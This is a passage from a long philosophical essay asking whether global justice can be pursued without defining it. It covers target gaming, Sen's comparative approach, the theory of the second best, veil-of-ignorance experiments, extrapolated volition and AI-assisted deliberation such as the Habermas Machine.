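The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern summarized the main objection to such targets: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People can often change a number without changing what it was supposed to represent. In England and Wales, inspectors estimated in 2014 that the police failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, and a parliamentary committee blamed numerical targets for encouraging this. Recorded crime had fallen, but victims whose reports went unrecorded had less access to justice than before.

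Governments could game the prison indicator in the same way. SDSN's *Unsentenced detainees* (2026), part of a yearly ranking of countries' progress on the UN goals, sets the long-term objective at 7% of prisoners. That figure is the average of the best-performing countries and isn't based on how long anyone may fairly wait for trial. The world could reach it by trying or releasing people sooner, but also by convicting 2.8 million of today's 3.6 million unsentenced prisoners overnight, with no evidence. Conversely, if a country with 1,000 prisoners, 300 of them unsentenced, freed 200 convicted petty thieves, its unsentenced share would rise from 30% to 37.5%. For the same reason, the fall in Latin America may reflect either quicker trials or more sentenced prisoners.

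Carbon accounting provides a clear case of a target displacing the goal it was meant to serve. Under a UN scheme, chemical plants in Russia could earn credits for destroying waste gases that warm the climate. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) found that some plants increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn these credits. Buyers could count the credits towards their own targets. The number of vaccine doses delivered also didn't show how many were usable. UNICEF, which handled the shipments, said that poorer countries had turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mostly because the doses were about to expire.

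People are more tempted to manipulate a number when they gain more by it. The Russian plants earned money from each credit, while a government that misses target 16.3 loses nothing, so large-scale cheating on the prison indicator is unlikely. Officials are more likely to neglect whatever the indicators leave out. World Justice Project researchers warn that judging a justice system only by the number of cases filed is like judging public health only by how many hospital beds are full. They prefer to ask people what legal problems they had and how these ended. Such surveys are also harder to manipulate, because a justice ministry can hurry convictions through the courts but has much less control over what people tell an interviewer.

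## Can a policy reduce injustice without a picture of perfect justice?

German judges could reject a climate law in 2021 without knowing their country's exact fair share of emissions. Sen thinks people can settle many questions of justice in the same way, by comparing the available options without deciding what perfect justice would be. If he is right, a planner does not need a full definition of justice, contrary to the definability objection.

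### Everest and Kilimanjaro

Philosophers call an account of a fully just society "ideal theory." Sen thinks they have given it far too much attention. He argues that people do not need such an account to compare actual options, and that having one would not be enough to compare them.

Sen uses an analogy to argue that comparing two policies does not require a picture of perfect justice. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain does not help anyone find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. A surveyor just measures both. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to abolish slavery, as Sen notes in *Reason and Justice* (2016), although Smith would probably have given markets a larger place in the society that followed. They did not have to settle that difference to agree on abolition.

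The second claim is that knowing the ideal is not enough to rank the societies that fall short of it. Suppose perfect justice requires a free press and a fair distribution of income. One country censors its newspapers but has little poverty, while another has a free press but a great deal of poverty. Both fall short of the ideal, but we can't tell from the ideal which failure is worse. The option that most resembles the ideal is also not always the next best. *Ideal Justice and Rational Dissent* (Hinsch, 2011) discusses Sen's example of someone who prefers red wine to white but may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red.

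### An option that nothing beats

Comparing options in pairs may leave some pairs unranked, but Sen argues that a planner can still choose reasonably. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. When a ranking covers every pair, the maximal options are also optimal. But suppose that *x* and *y* are both better than *z*, and nobody can rank *x* against *y*. Then *x* and *y* are both maximal, but neither is optimal. A reasonable person can choose either of them, but not *z*.

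Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who learns of two terrorist plots and can stop only one. The first would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the second would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen thinks Ashraf could reason as carefully as possible and still be unable to say that either outcome is at least as good as the other. The outcomes do not seem equally bad either, because then raising the number of victims to 1,001 would settle the question, which is hard to believe. Yet Ashraf can be quite sure that losing Nineveh is less terrible than losing the whole of Syria.

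Sen calls some gaps in a ranking tentative, because more information or thought would fill them. Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better. One stack was probably bigger, so a better-informed donkey could have ranked them, and even without that information, eating from either was better than starving. Sen calls other gaps assertive, because they remain when the reasoning is finished. A more capable planner could expect to fill tentative gaps but not assertive ones.

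People will leave different pairs of options unranked and will rank some pairs in opposite ways. Sen proposes to use the pairs that everyone ranks the same way after public discussion. These rankings form a shared partial ordering, which may be enough to choose a reform.

### One reform that every rule accepts

Comparing policies A, B and C, which the exact rules of distribution ranked differently, with the status quo shows how this works. Suppose the three groups now have well-being of 2, 8 and 20.

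| | Now | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being of each group | 2, 8, 20 | 3, 9, 25 | 6, 11, 17 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Total | 30 | 37 | 34 | 21 |
| Sum of square roots | 8.71 | 9.73 | 9.89 | 7.94 |
| Lowest group | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 18 | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| Groups below 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups below 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

B does better than the status quo on every measure except the last, where the two tie. A helps all three groups, but it widens the gap, so a strict egalitarian rejects it. C reduces the total and the sum of square roots, and it puts two more groups below 8. A utilitarian prefers A and a follower of leximin prefers C, but both can vote for B over the status quo. They can carry out that reform and tell whether it succeeded without agreeing on the best policy.

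Sen's idea of a maximal option does not single out B, however. No option beats A, B or C under all the rules, so all three are maximal, and only the status quo is excluded. A government that chose any maximal option could pick C, which several of the rules rank below doing nothing. To get B, it has to look for a change that every rule accepts, and then the result depends on where the society starts. If A were already in force, the utilitarian would block a move to B or C, because both have a lower total. Requiring agreement therefore protects whatever arrangement exists, even if most of the rules rank it low.

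Agreement also shrinks as more conceptions of justice must be satisfied. The four options make six pairs, and the next table adds one conception at a time.

| Conceptions that must agree | Pairs they rank alike | Reforms they all accept |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 | A, B |
| And prioritarian (square root) | 5 | A, B |
| And leximin | 2 | A, B |
| And strict equality | 1 | B |
| And sufficiency, at 6 and at 8 | 1 | B |
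| And a rule that no group may lose | 0 | None |

B takes three points from the richest group, so someone who thinks a government may never make one group worse off to help another will reject it. That person would accept A, but the egalitarian rejects A. Once one conception of justice rejects a policy, adding more conceptions cannot restore agreement on it.

Small differences in how people state a conception of justice can also change whether everyone accepts a policy. If the egalitarian measured inequality by the Gini coefficient instead of the gap between top and bottom, A would reduce it slightly, from 0.400 to 0.396. A would then be acceptable to everyone, including the person who forbids making any group worse off.

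### Starting from injustice

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper recommended a similar approach in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted reformers to find and fight the worst evils in their society rather than pursue its greatest ultimate good. People can agree that hunger is an evil more easily than they can agree on what an ideal society would be like. Popper also thought limited reforms, such as health insurance or courts of arbitration, were safer because a government could correct them if they went wrong. If it rebuilt a whole society at once, so much would change that nobody could tell which measure had caused which result.

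Judith Shklar, an American political theorist, complained in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) that philosophers treat injustice as only the absence of justice and so hardly study it. But she thought injustice could be hard to recognise. An earthquake looks like a misfortune until the survivors point out that the buildings fell because contractors ignored the safety code and bribed the inspectors. Officials and contractors then have an interest in still calling it bad luck. Shklar wanted people to listen first to those who say they have been wronged, although they too may be mistaken.

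Much of the public denies that some injustices exist. In countries with equal legal rights and decades of feminist reform, many citizens believe that men and women already have justice. Anyone who disagrees has to say what justice between the sexes requires and show where the country falls short, as Robeyns argues in *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010). She takes this as a reason to keep ideal theory. It is a good reason to have a standard for justice between the sexes, but a campaigner can defend that standard without a theory of perfect taxation or perfect courts.

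### Directions without a destination

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also try to guide policy without choosing an end state. They assume that machines will far surpass people at intellectual work, and ask how this should change the policies that people with different values already favour. They call the result a vector field, which in physics can be drawn as a map of arrows showing which way a force pushes at each point. Here, each arrow starts from someone's present view and shows how the policies they favour should change.

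In their notation, a person who now gives economic equality a weight of *X* should give it a weight of *f*(*X*) in the new circumstances. In the simplest case, *f* adds a fixed amount. Suppose three voters give equality weights of 1, 4 and 8, and the fixed amount is 2. Their weights become 3, 6 and 10. The voters disagree as much as before, but each now gives equality more weight.

The proposal is most convincing about dangers that threaten everyone. If advanced machines made it cheap to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, people of almost any political persuasion would have reason to put more effort into international cooperation than they do now. Bostrom and colleagues exclude shared directions that would benefit nobody. If two rivals each gained a stronger reason to attack the other, "attack each other more" would describe both changes, but neither rival would want it as a general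 policy. They also concede that the method works only if different views respond in simple patterns, because otherwise *f* is just a lookup table with a separate entry for every ideology.

Even where there is a pattern, voters whose views move in the same direction can still disagree on a policy. If the government currently gives equality a weight of 5, two of the three voters wanted less before the change and one wanted more. Afterwards two want more, but the first voter, at 3, still wants less. The shifts changed the majority view but did not produce the unanimous support that policy B had.

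### Does comparing need an ideal?

Hinsch thinks the mountain analogy is misleading. We can identify a mountain by pointing at it, but to judge institutions we must apply the same criteria to every option. An arrangement that fully met those criteria would be perfectly just. So anyone who can give reasons for preferring one imperfect society to another has at least some idea of perfect justice.

Hinsch is right that comparison needs a standard, since nobody can compare heights without knowing what height is. But some standards have no maximum. Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, observes that under utilitarianism justice can always increase, because total well-being could always be greater. A utilitarian can therefore rank societies without a picture of a perfect one. Hinsch himself allows that criteria may be enough for some choices between imperfect options without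 determining what the ideal would look like.

Valentini objects instead that Sen's examples are too easy. Nobody needs any theory, ideal or comparative, to know that a country that arrests people arbitrarily would be more just if it stopped. If a theory approved of arbitrary arrest, we would reject the theory. We need theories for questions on which our intuitions are weak or conflicting. Is it worse to arrest some citizens arbitrarily or to leave part of the population destitute? Is a country with the death penalty less just than one that has abolished it but suffers far more serious crime?

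Rawls's theory does answer some questions of this kind. It treats violations of basic liberties as worse than unequal opportunities, and unequal opportunities as worse than a failure to benefit the worst off. In *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice*, Riley applies the theory to three societies. The first excludes an ethnic group from politics and good jobs. The second protects everyone's liberties but leaves its poorest members worse off than they need be, and the third avoids both faults. Followers of Rawls can rank all three, but without the theory, they might not have been able to rank the last two. Rawls also compared arrangements that were all terrible. He thought enslaving prisoners of war could be an improvement on killing them if a society had no better option.

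So Sen exaggerated when he suggested that ideal theories are no help with comparisons. They can help a great deal, mostly because they contain priorities, but only for people who accept those priorities. A utilitarian, for example, has no reason to accept that a small loss of liberty is always worse than a large increase in poverty. A planner who adopts one theory gets a fuller ranking but loses the agreement that made Sen's less complete ranking attractive.

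### The nearest peak

A reform that makes a society more just today can still be a mistake if it limits later progress. In an example from Robeyns, a society stands at 50 on a scale where 100 is perfect justice. One reform would raise it to 70, but it could then get no higher than 80. Another would raise it only to 55 but would allow it to reach 95 later. Someone who compared only the immediate results would choose the first reform.

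Hinsch makes the same point with the example of hikers, who sometimes have to walk downhill to reach a higher summit. If they refuse to lose height, they will get stuck on the first small peak. In Stemplowska's political example, installing an acceptable dictator might make a country more just for the time being but could damage the democratic habits it will need later. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in 2010 that it matters which of two lower peaks is higher only if both lie on equally good routes to the highest one.

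This is a serious objection to choosing reforms one at a time, but it may not require a picture of perfect justice. In Robeyns's example, the planner has to know that one path leads to 80 and the other to 95, but not what a society at 100 would be like. The planner is still comparing imperfect societies, over a longer period. The length of each stage also matters. If each first stage lasts 20 years, people on the slower path live with 15 points less justice during that time, and the society needs 20 more years at 95 to make up the difference, by which time those people may be dead.

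Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, used landscapes to explain when an ideal would be useful. He treated similar societies as neighbouring points on a map, with height showing how just each one is. If the land rises smoothly to a single summit, reformers can use Sen's method and reach it by walking uphill. If the land has many peaks, it helps to know where the highest one is. But in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gaus pointed out that people can predict reasonably well only how societies close to their own would work. The ideal is likely to be far away, so any description of it is unreliable. He doubted that it made sense to give up a fairly certain nearby improvement for such an uncertain one.

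Rittel and Webber had already warned planners against relying on small steps. A government office that computerises an inefficient procedure will save money, but may then find the whole organisation harder to reform because it has invested in the old way of working. They also thought that public projects have effects that nobody can fully reverse, which weakens Popper's case that small reforms are safe. Much of this trouble comes from poor forecasting, though. A planner who could predict the results of each step would avoid many of these problems, so the danger of getting stuck on a local peak gives little support to premise 4.

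### When correcting one fault makes things worse

An ideal can also mislead reformers who use it as a checklist. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theory of the second best. An economy has to meet several conditions to be fully efficient, and they proved that if it cannot meet one of them, meeting more of the others may make matters worse.

Suppose only one firm makes a fertiliser that costs $2 a kilo to produce. At a price of *p* dollars, farmers buy 10 − *p* kilos a day. Each kilo does $4 of damage to a river where other people fish, and the government cannot tax or prevent the pollution. The firm makes the most profit by charging $6. If the government breaks up the monopoly, competition brings the price down to $2.

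| Per day | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Kilos sold | 4 | 8 |
| Value to farmers | $32 | $48 |
| Cost of production | $8 | $16 |
| Damage to the river | $16 | $32 |
| Net benefit | $8 | $0 |

A perfect market has neither monopoly nor unpaid damage. Here the government ends the monopoly, which brings the market closer to that description but destroys the entire benefit, because the high price had been limiting the pollution. The people who fish in the river are clearly worse off, since the damage to them has doubled.

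Valentini notes that affirmative action would violate fair equality of opportunity in a society without racial prejudice, but may be necessary to achieve it in a prejudiced one. A reformer who copied an ideal society's institutions into the real one would abolish affirmative action and make opportunities less equal.

Hinsch accepts such cases but thinks philosophers draw too much from them. Lipsey and Lancaster's conditions, such as free trade, are causes of a good result, not the standards by which we judge it good. If we count survival among the relevant features and give it proper weight, staying on the beach is closer to what made swimming the English Channel attractive than drowning three quarters of the way across, even though the drowned swimmer got further. His distinction is sound, but it also means that an ideal can guide people only after they have decided how much each feature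 matters, and disagreement about those weights was the original difficulty.

The problem of the second best also affects Popper's reformers, because removing the monopoly looked like a sensible way to fight an obvious evil. Sen's method works better, provided that the planner compares whole outcomes. A planner who compared the two columns of the table would keep the monopoly until there was a way to control the pollution.

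### How much is left to agree on?

Comparisons that everyone accepts may be too few to decide the questions governments argue about most. Robeyns describes two welfare states. The first has low taxes, little job security and many badly paid workers. The second has high taxes, a decent minimum wage and generous benefits, so fewer workers are poor, but more people are out of work for years. Whether the first is more just depends partly on whether it is worse to be poor or to be trapped in unemployment, and reasonable people disagree about that.

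If any impartial view can block agreement, even cases that seem easy may be hard to settle. Sen hopes for reasoned agreement that ending widespread hunger would advance justice. But some libertarians object on principle to taxing people for this purpose, and Stemplowska points out that on Sen's account justice would then not require the state to act. She expects "persistent inconclusiveness" over countless comparisons. Excluding the libertarians would solve the problem, but Sen would need a more definite conception of justice to justify excluding them.

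People can disagree even about the minimum that justice requires. Hinsch gives the example of the Noahide laws, seven rules that rabbis thought binding on all human beings. The list prohibits murder and theft, but also idolatry and blasphemy. Modern minimums are open to dispute too. Few people would defend the brutal subjugation of women, but people disagree about whether it is a gross injustice for a parliament to have few women.

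Riley goes further and suggests that if justice makes several conflicting demands, as Sen believes, even rough comparisons may have no basis. Policy B is a counterexample, because the rules conflict but still rank it above the status quo. But Riley is right that nothing guarantees such an option, as the rule against making any group worse off showed. According to *On Sen on comparative justice*, if values are as plural as Sen thinks, justice is also only one of them. People could then agree that a reform was more just and still reject it, for example because they expected it to start a civil war.

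Sen accepts that his approach leaves more questions open than Rawls's does, but does not see this as a fault. He thinks people can act on many of the most urgent problems, such as famine, preventable epidemics and severe undernourishment, without a complete ranking and without waiting for a world government. That seems right about the first steps. Stemplowska imagines a physics laboratory with nine men for every woman. One colleague thinks justice requires equal numbers, while another thinks it requires only enough women to prevent discrimination in future appointments. Both will support hiring that changes the ratio to eight to two. If the second colleague is satisfied at seven to three, they will disagree from then on.

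Once the three groups have adopted policy B, no further move is acceptable under all the rules. Agreement tends to run out like this as conditions improve. A method based on shared comparisons is therefore most useful where injustice is worst, and it has many uses in a world where millions of people go hungry or live in slavery. The method also considerably weakens the objection that justice for the world can't be defined, because governments can have a clear and defensible goal of making the world less unjust even if nobody can say what it would take to deliver justice to the whole world.

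Someone still has to make the remaining choices, such as the one between the two welfare states. Sen says that reason permits any maximal option, but this does not mean that whoever holds power may simply pick one. Stemplowska thinks Sen's best course would be to adopt a suitable democratic procedure, so that people who cannot agree on the answer might at least accept how they reached it.

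## Can a fair procedure take the place of a definition?

People who can't agree on what result would be just sometimes agree on a procedure for reaching one, an approach Stemplowska recommended to Sen. A world planner could also use a procedure instead of a definition, provided that a fair procedure can make its result just without a separate account of what a just result is.

### Cakes, trials and card games

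People design most fair procedures to meet a standard they already have. This is true of both Rawls's cake-cutting rule, which he called perfect procedural justice, and a criminal trial, which he called imperfect because trials sometimes reach the wrong verdict. A planner without a standard could design neither.

Rawls's main example of pure procedural justice was gambling. Suppose five friends each bring $100 to a card game. The odds are even, nobody cheats and anyone may stop. If one of them goes home with $420 and the others with $20 each, the result is fair, as any other result would have been. Only pure procedural justice avoids the definability objection, and only if the procedure is actually carried out. If a burglar took $80 from each of four people, the result would not be fair just because they could have lost the same sums at cards.

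### One veil, two rules

Rawls wanted to find the principles of justice by a fair procedure. He defined them as the principles that free and rational people, each looking after their own interests, would accept "in an initial position of equality". Behind the veil of ignorance, these people do not know their own class, talents or beliefs about how to live, so nobody can choose principles that favour themselves. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed almost the same test in the 1950s, but he expected people to choose different principles.

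Policies A, B and C from the earlier example give three equal-sized groups well-being of (3, 9, 25), (6, 11, 17) and (7, 7, 7). Someone with an equal chance of landing in each group can expect 12.3 under A, 11.3 under B and 7 under C. Harsanyi thought a rational person would choose A, and so would follow the utilitarian rule. Rawls thought people would look at the worst position under each policy and choose C.

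Much of the difference comes from how Harsanyi and Rawls treat probability. Harsanyi gave each chooser an equal chance of being anyone. Rawls's choosers have no basis for any probabilities, because the veil also hides how many people are rich or poor. Harsanyi's figures also measured well-being and already allowed for people's dislike of risk. If the figures in the example were incomes, and well-being rose with the square root of income, his chooser would prefer B. Rawls, by contrast, compared primary goods, and thought people would care little about gains above a decent minimum but might find it intolerable to fall below it. He added that the choosers must be able to keep their agreement, which would be hard for anyone who ended up with 3 under policy A.

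Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a person who always followed Rawls's rule of guarding against the worst case would turn down a wonderful job in Chicago because the plane from New York might crash. This is a good argument against using the rule for everyday decisions, but Rawls recommended it only for a choice that people make once, without knowing the probabilities, when some outcomes would be unbearable.

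Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, tested the idea that the fear of losing essential goods leads people to choose Rawls's rule. Participants in Taiwan chose how to divide money between two players before learning which one they would be. The options ranged from 240 and 0 to an equal split of 80 each. Everyone then earned 30 for each slider they moved to the exact middle of a line. In one version, only players who had received at least 75 could see a numerical scale, which made the task much easier. The most unequal split gave an average of 120 and half a chance of getting the scale, while the equal split gave 80 and the scale for certain. The equal split therefore paid more on average for anyone who could finish at least three more sliders with the scale than without it.

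A clear majority of participants followed Rawls's rule when losing the scale was this bad. In two earlier experiments that used only money, 9% and 13.7% did. But a person who maximised average winnings would often have made the same choice, so the result fits Harsanyi's theory as well as Rawls's. If falling to the bottom is disastrous enough, the two theories recommend the same policy.

Rawls admitted that he wanted to define the choosers' situation so that it gave the desired solution. He would adjust the veil if it led to principles that seemed clearly unjust, and adjust his judgements if the principles seemed better. This is a sensible way to work out a conception of justice, but anyone who corrects a procedure by its results already has some idea of what a just result is.

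### What groups choose behind the veil

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, thought Harsanyi and Rawls had failed to agree because each had tried to work out alone what a group would decide. They ran 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In most of the experiments, the group discussed four principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one:

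- Make the lowest income as high as possible.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible, but guarantee everyone a minimum (a floor).
- Make the average as high as possible, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

The group's choice determined real payments. In most experiments, a random draw then assigned each student to an income class. In others, students earned money by correcting spelling mistakes in dense texts by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, a task they knew nothing about beforehand.

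Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose the highest possible average with a floor. Ten groups chose the highest average alone, and only one chose the highest possible minimum, the principle closest to Rawls's. The floor was the most popular choice in all three countries, including Poland, which was then under communist rule. One student wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

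Despite this impressive agreement, the winning principle leaves the level of the floor open. Among the three policies, a floor of 3 selects A, a floor of 5 selects B and a floor of 7 selects C. A low floor gives Harsanyi's choice and a high enough floor gives Rawls's, so groups that agree on having a floor may still disagree as much as Harsanyi and Rawls do. The groups did set different floors, with averages of about $10,300 to $11,300 a year at the three North American universities and $19,700 in Warsaw.

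The experimenters also wrote the list of principles. *The Deliberative Justice Project* used a nearly identical list with 94 groups of Americans. In one recorded discussion, a man asked whether his group could combine a floor with a limit on the gap, and the moderator told him they had to pick one.

Other researchers have found more support for favouring the worst off. In a Japanese experiment, Ogami, Taniguchi and Shibutani (2018) found that people who did not know their own place preferred a society whose lowest income was higher to one whose average income was higher. *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* (2021) reports that ordinary people supported Rawls's rule in online surveys, though not for Rawls's reasons or Harsanyi's. *Decisions behind the veil*, however, found wide support for utilitarianism, together with fair equality of opportunity. The veil seems to make people take the worst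 off seriously, but how much weight they give them depends on the options, the stakes and the question they are asked.

### Working out what people would want

In the experiments, people only had to imagine not knowing who they were. Some AI researchers have proposed a more ambitious procedure, in which a very capable system works out what people would want if they understood far more than they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the best-known version, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, called the general strategy indirect normativity. People specify a method for finding the right goal, rather than the goal itself, and leave the system to carry it out. Bostrom favoured this because earlier generations were confidently wrong about morality, and ours may be too.

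Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* illustrates the theory with a friend who asks you for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would want it if they knew what you know. Yudkowsky would extend a person's present wishes to what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and had better self-understanding and more self-control. Ancient Greeks who had to give a powerful machine a permanent goal might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. If they had told it to follow what they would want after much more thought, they could have escaped that mistake.

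On this theory, the right thing for a person to do is whatever the extrapolation would yield, so the answer exists even though nobody has enough computing power to find it. This contradicts premise 4 of the definability objection, because greater intelligence and computing power would supply the missing specification, at least for one person.

A policy for the world needs the extrapolations of billions of people to agree, and the theory does not guarantee this. Arbital defines "right" separately for each person at a given moment, so two people's extrapolations could differ without either person being mistaken. The proposal also seems to assume that the order in which people hear arguments has little effect on their conclusions. The system must also distinguish good arguments from ones that merely persuade. Arbital gives the example of a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain, and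 proposes judging arguments by the tests of validity that people would themselves endorse.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues do not assume that people would agree on everything. *Aligned to whom?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says the system should look for points on which people would converge. Where they disagree at the deepest level, it should look for higher-level principles that they share. The aim is to solve enough problems to avoid catastrophe, which is much less than full justice. If people's extrapolated wishes agreed about famine but not about income tax, the system would know to prevent famine and might have to leave taxes alone. The website also calls the question of whom to align AI to a distraction from stopping dangerous AI development.

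Some experimental evidence counts against expecting much convergence. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* summarises an experiment in which some participants stated their moral views behind a veil of ignorance before making choices about money. This reflection made them less selfish but drove supporters of equality and supporters of efficiency further apart. A few minutes of reflection is much less than the vast improvement Yudkowsky had in mind, but the result suggests that reducing selfishness can expose disagreements about principles as well as resolve them.

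A simulated discussion may also reflect the simulator more than it reflects people. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents. In the main version, 29 of 33 groups chose the highest average with a floor, compared with 23 of 34 human groups in the original data. With Chinese models, however, 14 groups chose the highest possible minimum and 15 chose a floor, compared with 4 and 21 with American models. When the agents worked in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 in English. A better simulator might remove these differences, but even a perfect prediction that people would accept a tax is not an agreement to pay it.

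### Procedures that people have tried

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, works with people's actual opinions. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that norms are valid only if everyone affected could accept them in free discussion. British participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a public policy question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select a statement. The participants then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

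The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. This modest lead shows that people liked the wording, but not that a policy based on it would be just. A follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), explains that "common ground" here means statements people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. Such a statement can clarify what a group still has to vote on or negotiate.

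*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several criticisms. Volpe objects that building a system to maximise agreement rests on a misunderstanding of Habermas, who did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already expresses a view of what discussion is for. Reading and writing also take time, which limits how many people can take part. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would remove the limit, but each representative would have to predict what its owner would say, which brings back the difficulties of simulation.

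In 2021, the Global Assembly used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world, who discussed the climate crisis online before the UN summit in Glasgow. According to Carnegie Endowment (2023), the assembly's design assumed that citizens can bring about change with or without support from institutions. A second assembly met in 2026 to discuss food and climate. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, reports that its 105 members came from 60 countries and met twice a week for seven weeks. One member was Anna Mbabazi, a dairy farmer from western Uganda. Global Assemblies' *Insights and news from the Global Citizens' Assembly* presents the results, which included 22 calls to action. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes how local groups could also organise their own community assemblies.

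A lottery is close to Rawls's card game, because nobody has a prior claim to a seat and an equal chance seems fair. But if 105 seats were allocated in proportion to the world's population, each member would stand for about 78 million people, and Denmark would have roughly one chance in thirteen of getting a member. The assemblies could also only make recommendations. In November 2025 the Brazilian presidency of the UN climate summit launched a Citizens' Track linked to a permanent assembly. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) called this a direct, formal role for ordinary citizens, but governments still make the decisions. The assemblies have shown that people from very different countries can deliberate together and produce proposals, but not yet that the rest of the world would accept being bound by those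 proposals.

### Who decides how to decide?

Before the 2026 assembly met, somebody had to choose its subject, size and length. These choices affect whose interests count, so they are also questions of justice. If people need a fair procedure to settle them, they also need a fair way to choose that procedure, and so on without end. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), DeepMind researchers who studied the veil of ignorance acknowledged part of this problem, saying that how to choose values for AI by a fair and inclusive process was still an open question.

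A common view is that everyone a decision affects should take part in making it. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the decision is. If a country votes on damming a river, people downstream in the next country are affected only if it approves the dam. He concluded that the safe course is to include everyone who might be affected, which means almost everybody. This makes inclusion easier for a world policy than for a national one, since nobody has to draw a border between living people. But including everyone alive still leaves out people not yet born. Yudkowsky and his colleagues would include all living humans, because that is the obvious group to agree on, and let future people and animals count through living humans' concern for them. People in 2200 would therefore get little if that concern were weak.

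The procedure for combining people's views can decide the result. In the example with three policies, a majority vote among the groups selects B, a chooser with equal chances of being anyone selects A, and Rawls's choosers select C. Each procedure could reasonably be called fair. A planner who knows what each will produce is in effect choosing a policy when choosing a procedure, and Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect voting method based on rankings alone. The decision rule also affects how long people speak. In *The Deliberative Justice Project*, when a group of five included only one or two women, each woman spoke for about a minute and a half longer if the decision had to be unanimous than if a majority was enough.

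Even the time limit affects whether a group agrees. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, 83 groups had to decide unanimously, and only seven failed. All seven were in Warsaw, where the organisers held a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock. The North American groups could talk for as long as any member wanted, and all of them agreed.

A procedure that would be chosen under its own rules could end the regress, but this wouldn't show that it is fair. A dictator will always vote for dictatorship, and a unanimity rule survives as long as one person wants to keep it. In 2000 the economist Semih Koray proved that, among voting rules that treat the options alike and respect unanimous preferences, only dictatorships choose themselves in every possible contest with other rules. People have to begin with some judgement about justice from outside the procedure, such as that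 everyone's interests count equally.

### Is it easier to agree on a procedure?

A defender of procedures can accept all this and reply that people can agree on a procedure without an endless chain of justification. Two families who disagree about which film to see may happily toss a coin. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a general reason why people might agree on a rule. A voting rule will govern many future decisions, and people can't foresee which of them they will win. This uncertainty works rather like a natural veil of ignorance, giving them more reason to choose a rule that is fair to everyone.

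Researchers have found that people care about procedures for their own sake. In a survey of 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, Tom Tyler found that their view of the legitimacy of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought officials had treated them fairly than on whether they got what they wanted. In a 2005 experiment, Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels found that people were more willing to accept an unequal share if it came from an unbiased lottery than if another player had chosen it.

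A large set of later experiments, published in 2019 by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, weakens the case. Fair procedures did make people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. A coin toss is a good way to choose a film because neither family minds very much about the result. A world planner's decisions would impose large losses on some people, and a fair procedure might not be enough to make them accept those losses.

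Governments also know much more than Buchanan and Tullock's voters about how a voting rule will affect them. Denmark and India know before they negotiate that they would count equally under one vote per country, and that India would outvote Denmark by more than 200 to one under one vote per person. When countries founded the United Nations in 1945, the great powers insisted on vetoes in the Security Council, and the others accepted them because there would otherwise have been no organisation.

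Climate negotiations provide evidence on both sides. Governments had never agreed on fair shares of the carbon budget, but almost all of them accepted the Paris Agreement's procedure because it let each one set its target by its own idea of fairness. Governments have found it much harder to agree on a procedure that could overrule them. The countries in the UN climate convention have met since 1995 without adopting a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus, and a few governments that benefit from delay can hold up all the others.
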